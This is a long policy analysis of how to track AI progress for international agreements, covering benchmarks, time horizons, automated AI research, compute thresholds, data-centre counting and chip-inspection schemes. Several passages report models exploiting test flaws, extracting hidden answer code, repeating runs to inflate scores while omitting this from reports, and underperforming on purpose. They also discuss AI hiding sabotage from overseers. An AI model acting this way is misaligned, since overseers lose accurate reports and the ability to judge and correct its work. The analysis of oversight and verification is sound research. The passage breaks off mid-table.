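In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects it was tested on. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The testers could evaluate Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to it. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

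This is the best of these tests for judging economic effects, because clients don't pay for work that is only partly right. Scores are also still well below the maximum, so the test can measure further progress. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and mostly self-contained. An employee also has to find out what the client really wants and keep track of a project for months, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that AI could replace a whole profession.

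Results also depend on which work is tested. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) test models only in fields where they expect frontier AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. The best model they tested scored 12% in November 2026, which is close to Fable 5's rate on freelance projects, but the two figures are unrelated.

### What else moves a score

A model may score well on a test because it was trained on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the chart's tasks come from a benchmark called HCAST, whose public paper describes each task. The original chart had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, and many of them were cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, without seeing any test questions. The post gives no evidence that any company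 did this on purpose. METR keeps some tasks private and requires model providers not to retain its data. This protects the answers, but the topics are still public.

Test scores also depend on the software around a model. Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* quotes the Remote Labor Index's makers as saying that when the index rose to 16.1%, the new models had stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and check its work. Some of the rise therefore came from the software. On ARC-AGI-3, software that preserved Astra's reasoning raised its score by 37 percentage points. An agreement could require standard software for tests, but companies would still use better software for their own work, and the danger depends on what they can do with it.

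Money has a similar effect. METR limits how much text each model can read and write in each attempt. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. A test with an ordinary budget could easily miss what agents can do with that much spending.

Cheating by models also makes their abilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Whoever runs a test for an agreement would need to decide how to count them before seeing the result, because afterwards each side would favour the rule that suited it.

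Errors can also go the other way: OpenAI reported in November 2026 that models sometimes deliver less than they can.

Even a perfect test would only produce a reading when there is a new model to test. The measured horizon rose from just under 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. If an agreement had required a response at 8 hours, no model would have come close enough to that threshold first to serve as a warning. METR takes at least one or two weeks to test a model, and it doesn't cover every model. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were missing from its page of published horizons in the summer.

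### High scores and useful work

Software maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a well-known bug-fixing test, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The code worked, but it was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, problems that an automatic scorer can't detect.

Some of the best evidence on this gap comes from OpenAI, which estimated how often coding agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

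| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what a work-week horizon would suggest. They also vary widely by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also thinks the gap is growing.

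He is right about the gap, but his conclusion about growth depends on the 80% standard. Fitting METR's curve to the two rows above, treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 but still very fast. The 80% horizon barely rises, from about 13 minutes to 16. So AI got much better at occasionally finishing long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on two data points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data.

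Results from real work may also understate what the agents can do. Researchers probably give them harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress, and some of the tasks may be impossible for anyone. Naam's figures of 33 and 41 are also converted from Epoch's index, because METR had not measured the models in question.

Still, other tests also show a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which takes judgment and has no answer key.

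This error matters for a race because governments that treat benchmark horizons as a measure of practical power may think a rival is closer to a decisive advantage than it is. The missile race of the 1950s began with the same kind of mistake.

### How past forecasts turned out

A measure gives early warning only if its trend predicts what comes next. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to a 40-hour work week around November 2027. It reached that length in the autumn of 2026, about a year earlier than the long-run trend predicted.

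Some people expected even faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt reviewed arguments for very fast progress, which implied that horizons might reach 8 hours by August of that year. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. This result also seemed to count against *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which progress keeps accelerating. One commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read the scenario's chart as showing an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

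Five months later, progress was instead outpacing forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes Cotra's January forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, and by November the reported value was about 40 hours. Early in the year, people also discussed in *METR Time Horizons* the possibility that the fast pace was temporary and that the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of 2026, but in November it was 3.6 months.

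By then, *AI 2027* looked too slow in at least one respect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the speed-up of research at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. Anyone who had dismissed the scenario because of GPT-5's score would have become less concerned at the wrong time.

On this record, the trend predicts general ability a year ahead fairly well, with an error of perhaps a factor of three. It is much worse at predicting a particular danger. METR published Mythos Preview's time horizon of "at least 16 hours" on 8 May, after Anthropic had warned in April about the software flaws the model could find. Defenders couldn't have worked out what to look for from that figure anyway.

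A general measure is most useful for deciding how early to prepare. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. Governments that needed a year to prepare a response to AI with a 1,000-hour horizon would therefore have to start when horizons reached about 100 hours. That is little more than one doubling beyond the level reported in November 2026.

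## Signs that AI is automating AI research

Preparing a year ahead works only if progress continues at its current speed. If AI sped up AI research enough to halve the doubling time of time horizons, a government preparing for a 1,000-hour horizon would have to start when horizons reach about 10 hours instead of 100. The best models passed 10 hours in early 2026.

Many people in the field therefore watch most closely for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers with little human help. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that, according to the employees' statement on pacing, the leading companies believe they are on the verge of it. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind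 the Curtain* (2026). *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), by the Chinese tech writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, reports that OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" and aims for a fully automated researcher in March 2028. These companies benefit from seeming close to the goal, so their forecasts need checking against other evidence.

### The feedback loop and its brakes

AI systems that help with research can speed up the development of better systems, which can then help even more. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, calls the full automation of this process recursive self-improvement.

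Progress won't necessarily accelerate when AI automates AI research. Each generation of AI may make research faster, but the next improvement may also take more work, because researchers find the easy ones first. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, each generation doubles the speed of research, and each needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The second generation then takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, the third less than 7, and the fourth about 5. If each generation needs three times as much work instead, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far automation could go.

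Three things could slow the loop:

- **Compute:** Thousands of AI researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, and running the AI researchers takes chips too.
- **Time:** A training run that takes three months will delay the next step by three months, however quickly someone planned it.
- **Human checking:** Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as AI writes more of the company's code.

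Of the things that slow AI research, checking matters most for safety, but it is also the easiest for a company to cut back in a race. A company can reduce checking immediately, whereas getting more chips takes time.

Automation may speed up safety research less than other AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. That could make safety research harder to automate, in which case capabilities would get further ahead of it.

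### How much faster research could get

If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For example, if a project used to take 100 days, with p = 0.8 and s = 10, the unchanged part still takes 20 days and the other 80 days of work shrink to 8. The project now takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If all AI research sped up that much, then in the six months a government might take to respond, the field would complete research that used to take about 21 months.

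| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If AI does 80% of research work, even infinitely fast AI can't speed up research more than fivefold. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more kinds of work, so the share of work it does is usually more informative than its speed at any one task.

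The formula treats p and s as fixed, although both would rise as models improved. It assumes that the project stays the same, but people may run many more experiments if each takes less effort. It also leaves out the time people spend checking AI's work. If checking AI's part took a tenth as long as that part once did, the project would last 36 days instead of 28, and the speed-up would drop to 2.8. Measuring p is also difficult, because it is a share of the time the work used to take, which is much harder to measure than a share of the code. Even a correct estimate of the research speed-up wouldn't give the speed-up in AI progress, because later discoveries may be harder.

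### What the companies report

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies' use of AI in research. *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), a German blog post on the letter, gives some of the figures. The average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of AI work for each day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI leads 26% of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimates from internal data that models are improving about twice as fast as a result.

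These figures are consistent only if AI is also speeding up work that people lead. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35. To double the pace, the other 74% would have to go about 1.5 times as fast. That is plausible, but "leads" could mean many things, and a share of projects isn't necessarily a share of time.

According to Anthropic's June report, as of May Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without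 AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Coding activity can greatly overstate output. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Someone still has to decide what is worth building, fit the pieces together and test the result, and more code can mean more of that work. An agreement with a threshold for lines of code would therefore be a bad idea, even if companies didn't manipulate the count.

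Anthropic's experiments are more informative because they measure results. With each model release, Anthropic tests how much faster the model can make a training program run. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the program is small and the goal is fixed, and Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speed-up of real training.

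In a more open project, Anthropic's agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method didn't work as well on full-size models.

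Anthropic also tried to test research judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may be getting better at avoiding mistakes, but these figures are no reason to think it could replace a good researcher.

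### Tests with open questions

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked models to discover a new training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and the models hadn't seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

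GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it also slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared the two methods after equal training time, the figure dropped to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their work look better than it was. Scores vary by chance between training runs, so anyone who repeats a useless method often enough will eventually get a good result. The models did this, and their records show they recognised it would inflate their scores. Fable 5's final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that relied on such reports might overestimate how fast its research was going.

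GPT-6 Astra did better, but its training data probably included the human method. This problem will recur in monitoring, because a test of discovery stops working once models have been trained on descriptions of the discovery. Testers will need a steady supply of unpublished research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that hadn't yet been published. For each question, the agents got six days, $3,000 for using the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a major conference.

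The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This surprised most of Kirgis's co-authors. In a survey before the experiments, nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the original researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

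The agents' judgment was much worse than their engineering. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their AI reviewers found many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

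Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they had their own views on how to answer the question. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both this test and Epoch AI's first round.

On the other side, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a paper produced entirely by an AI system passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so the bar was low. Peer review is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a major conference reviewed the same papers twice, and the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

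AI's results in mathematics are harder to dismiss. Models can now solve research-level problems that people hadn't, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which is good evidence that AI can have original ideas. It is weaker evidence that AI can run a research programme. Mathematicians can check a finished proof by computer, so a model can try many ideas and quickly discard the bad ones. But someone with a new idea for training AI may need weeks of expensive experiments to find out whether it works, and even then the result may be luck.

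How much this matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. AI is already good at that kind of work. If Anthropic is right, research could speed up a lot before any model can write a paper worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. The tests are therefore better evidence against full automation than against a large speed-up.

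### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated research and its effects. Epoch AI instead divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings would show whether AI is starting to do new kinds of work.

The most useful indicators differ in who can see them:

| Indicator | What automation would look like | Who can see it | Main weakness |
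|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | AI leads more projects, and staff spend more time directing and reviewing it | The company, and auditors with access to its records | Companies may define "done by AI" differently |
| Compute per researcher | More chips for each person | The company exactly, outsiders roughly | It also rises when a company trains larger models |
| Time between models | Shorter gaps between equally large improvements | Anyone for released models, only the company for internal ones | A company can hold models back or release small updates |
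| Human approval of changes | More changes take effect without a person's approval | The company, and auditors with access to its records | An approval may be only a glance |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | A faster fall each year | The company, and outsiders for some models | Better data can have the same effect |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research | More frequent or more serious incidents | The company, if it detects them | AI systems may hide them |

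Outsiders can estimate how many researchers a company employs from sites such as LinkedIn, but a falling headcount could be a late sign of automation. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable before full automation, because each would direct more AI. A company might therefore keep hiring until shortly before it needed far fewer people.

The measures are more useful together. If AI took part in more important decisions while people found more faults in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

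Companies already rate their own models' ability to automate AI research, but each company wrote its own thresholds, so the ratings don't show which is further ahead. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" category for AI self-improvement. FutureSearch reports that Google listed Gemini 4 Argon as not having reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. The ratings would be easier to compare if outsiders ran the same tests on every company's models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for mandatory testing for four risks, including automated research.

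Publishing the internal figures could make a race worse. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive measures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide figures. There are so few frontier companies that even an average reveals something about each one. If it covered two companies, each could calculate the other's exact figure from the average and its own.

### The red line on self-improvement

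In 2024 an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, proposed a red line: no AI system should be able to improve itself or another AI system "without explicit human approval and assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) supported action on the risk but found that nobody had settled what would count as meaningful approval.

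One difficulty is deciding what a person has to approve. If a manager tells a thousand agents to make the next model better at programming, that could count as approval for everything they do. Requiring approval for every change would either stop most automated research or turn approval into a formality, because a researcher at OpenAI who did nothing but review would have one minute for every six minutes of AI work.

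The word "improve" is also vague. Claude already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and some of that code helps train later Claude models. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. A sensible rule would let an AI fix a bug in a training program but not redesign the next model on its own.

The approver also has to understand the proposal. Someone who read only Sol's report in Epoch AI's test wouldn't have known about the repeated runs and might have approved a worthless method. Having another AI check the report would help only if people had good reason to trust that AI. Chan and colleagues define oversight as both understanding the research and exercising informed control over it, so approval by someone who doesn't understand the proposal wouldn't count.

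Clymer and colleagues suggest a threshold that avoids some of these problems. By their definition, AI has automated most of a company's research when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If losing half the staff halved output, a company would reach this point when AI more than doubled output. Anthropic's employees estimated in March that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, though such estimates are often too high. Some companies may therefore have passed this threshold already, although Clymer and colleagues wanted safeguards in place before anyone reached it and expected most of them to take over two years to prepare. They also stressed that their thresholds were for communication and shouldn't trigger action automatically.

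AI reaches their second, higher threshold when a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could use it to develop catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. The failures in the two research tests suggest that the public models tested had not yet reached this threshold.

Governments are now considering similar principles. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants a G20 deal in 2027, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). Defining "control" will be as hard as defining "approval".

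A narrower rule would be easier to check. It could require a named person to approve a few important steps, such as starting a large training run, giving agents new permissions, or changing the systems that monitor them. An auditor could check what the approver had read and for how long. The auditor could also adapt one of Chan and colleagues' proposed experiments by hiding sabotage in some requests and counting how much of it approvers caught. If they missed most of it, their approval would be worth very little.

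## Counting chips, data centres and projects

Most signs of automated research are visible only inside the company doing it. The chips, buildings and electricity used for frontier AI are much harder to hide, and developers need them before they can train a model. Tracking them can therefore give warning before there is a model to test.

### How much compute a training run takes

Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running AI. Researchers usually estimate the number of operations in a training run with a simple formula:

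training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 10¹² parameters that trains on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

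That is just under 10²⁶, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The total is also nine times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California counts later fine-tuning too, so the developer would cross its threshold with a little over 10²⁵ operations of further training.

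Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below both thresholds.

Outsiders often don't know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on, but they can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that developers now use for training. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the training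 compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

### Chips sold and data centres built

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, compared with about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power sold by the start of 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips.

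Chip companies rarely publish exact sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from revenue, prices, media reports and analysts' estimates. In the simplest case, a company that earned $30 billion from chips at an average price of $30,000 must have sold about a million. Most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of two, which is how much sales grow in nine months. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, because it discloses the most, and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips.

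Customs records help show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Smuggled chips would be missing from customs records.

Data centres are easier to locate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November was the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

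Data centres rank differently by power than by computing capacity. Colossus 2 has less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity, because its hardware performs more computation per watt. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

To estimate a site's power, the researchers often start from the roof. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and the machines that remove the heat are usually large enough to see from space. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

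power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. They then infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, and use it to work out the number of chips from the power.

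Estimating a data centre's power from its visible cooling equipment can go badly wrong. The researchers once mistook the condensers at Fairwater for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of chips. The researchers expect about 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Gaps in coverage are a bigger problem. In early December their list included about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

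The method also works in countries that publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images, that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the first figure was lowered from 89,000 on 6 November. An error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion that Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2, with only about 7% of its capacity.

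The Federation of American Scientists studied sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and found that company announcements didn't always match the construction visible in satellite images. An agreement on data centres would need at least to compare the two. The federation's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who doubt that satellites are much use here and argue, fairly, that images on their own reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use.

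Photographs don't show who is using the chips or what for. Rental deals between AI companies and data-centre owners are often secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless providers have to identify their customers.

### Counting projects and money

Before chip counts existed, researchers tried to count AGI projects. Seth Baum found 45 in 2017, and he, McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy found 72 in a 2020 update. The increase could reflect better searching as well as new projects. The larger drawback is that the count gives a small university group the same weight as Google DeepMind, so it is a poor guide to how close anyone is to AGI. It is more useful for deciding whom to invite to an agreement.

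Spending may be a more informative measure. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell when AGI had become mainly a matter of money. Some problems need one deep insight after another, so even a thousand extra researchers hardly help. Others, which they describe as having a large "surface area", divide into parts that many teams can work on at once. No budget could have produced an atomic bomb between 1932 and 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942, physicists had a list of engineering problems that more money could help them solve faster, a stage Levin and Maas call a runway.

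Levin and Maas took the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as models of what a state might spend on a runway. At its peak, each cost about 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020. They thought only a few rich states could afford that for AGI. They noted that no AI lab had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, and took this as evidence that nobody saw a runway yet.

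That evidence now points the other way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Capital spending on AI across all companies is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Much of this spending goes to serving customers, and investors can be wrong about how close AGI is. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on AI from 1983 to 1993 in what Levin and Maas consider a premature attempt. But private companies have clearly concluded that more spending leads to progress, and they have invested without needing government funding.

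Levin and Maas worried most about how governments would react when they noticed that AGI was within reach. A state gives up little by holding back while AGI seems far away. Once it believes that enough spending could produce AGI within a few years, holding back means giving up much more, and it may change its policy suddenly. Mutual caution breaks down in the RAND model for a similar reason. An agreement that has lasted for years may therefore be weaker than it looks, and a sudden jump in a state's AI budget could be an early sign that cooperation is failing.

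### A threshold after two years

The compute used to train a model is an imperfect guide to what it can do. *Power & grid demand*, a page that republishes Epoch AI's figures, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶ operations and GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵. GPT-5 came out about five months later and was the better model, but a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered only GPT-4.5.

The problem grows with time, because better algorithms lower the compute that a given ability needs. Suppose that regulators ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations because any model that can attack power grids needs at least that much. Suppose also that the compute needed for this ability halves every eight months, that a dollar buys twice as much compute after two years, and that the largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁶ in countries without the ban and grows fivefold a year:

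| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the dangerous ability | 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| Cost of that compute | $100 million | $25 million | about $6 million |
| Largest training run anywhere | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ |

Within months, a developer could build the dangerous model without breaking the rule. After two years, the model would need an eighth of the compute and cost a sixteenth as much, so far more developers could afford it.

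A reporting law with the same compute threshold would have the opposite fault. If it was meant to cover only the frontier, it would by then cover models trained with less than 1% of the compute of the largest one. Regulators can keep changing the threshold, but they need to know how fast algorithms are improving, and companies keep many of those improvements secret. Partly for this reason, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would also restrict research into better algorithms.

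A limit on training also doesn't cover the compute used to run a model afterwards. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the model from the first example would match its training compute after processing 4.5 × 10¹³ tokens. A company with more chips can run more copies or run each one for longer on a task. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on both training and running AI.

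Developers can also spread training over several sites. Ten sites with 20,000 H100-equivalents each could do 10²⁶ operations in about a week at 40% of peak speed, or in two weeks if slow connections between the sites halved that speed. With hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, each site would need only about 17 megawatts, whereas Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will reach 100 megawatts.

### Checking a limit on compute

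Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could do 10²⁶ operations in about 32 hours at 40% of peak speed, while Horinger would need 18 days. Any large data centre can therefore exceed a limit of this size. To tell whether one has, an inspector must find out what its chips were doing.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check whether large training runs follow agreed rules. At random moments, each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in its memory and record a short digital fingerprint of that copy. The developer would keep a transcript of every large training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector who found a fingerprint could ask for the matching transcript, check that it was genuine, and see whether the run had followed the rules. Governments would also track every chip from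 the factory, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run that lasts 30 days. If each chip saves a copy every 10 days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will hold evidence by the end. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.95% chance of exposing the run, and k chips have a chance of

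1 − (1 − 0.0095)ᵏ.

This reaches 90% at about 240 chips. Copies from early in a run don't prove that it exceeded the limit, because the developer could have stopped there, so Shavit's method guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit.

Shavit assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as powerful as an H100. Catching 90% of runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

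The number of inspections rises in proportion to the world's total compute. If the stock of 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 grew 2.6-fold during the year, it is now somewhat larger than Shavit assumed, and the same job would take about 300 inspectors. Two more years of growth at that pace would raise the number of inspectors to about 2,000. Raising the limit to 10²⁶ would cut the number needed to a tenth, so inspection suits the largest runs best.

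Shavit's design depends on chips that owners can't secretly tamper with. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for combinations of methods that would still work if one failed. They interviewed 18 experts and considered only rules on the use of thousands of chips for months at a time. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it can detect | How ready it is | What secrets it exposes |
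|---|---|---|---|
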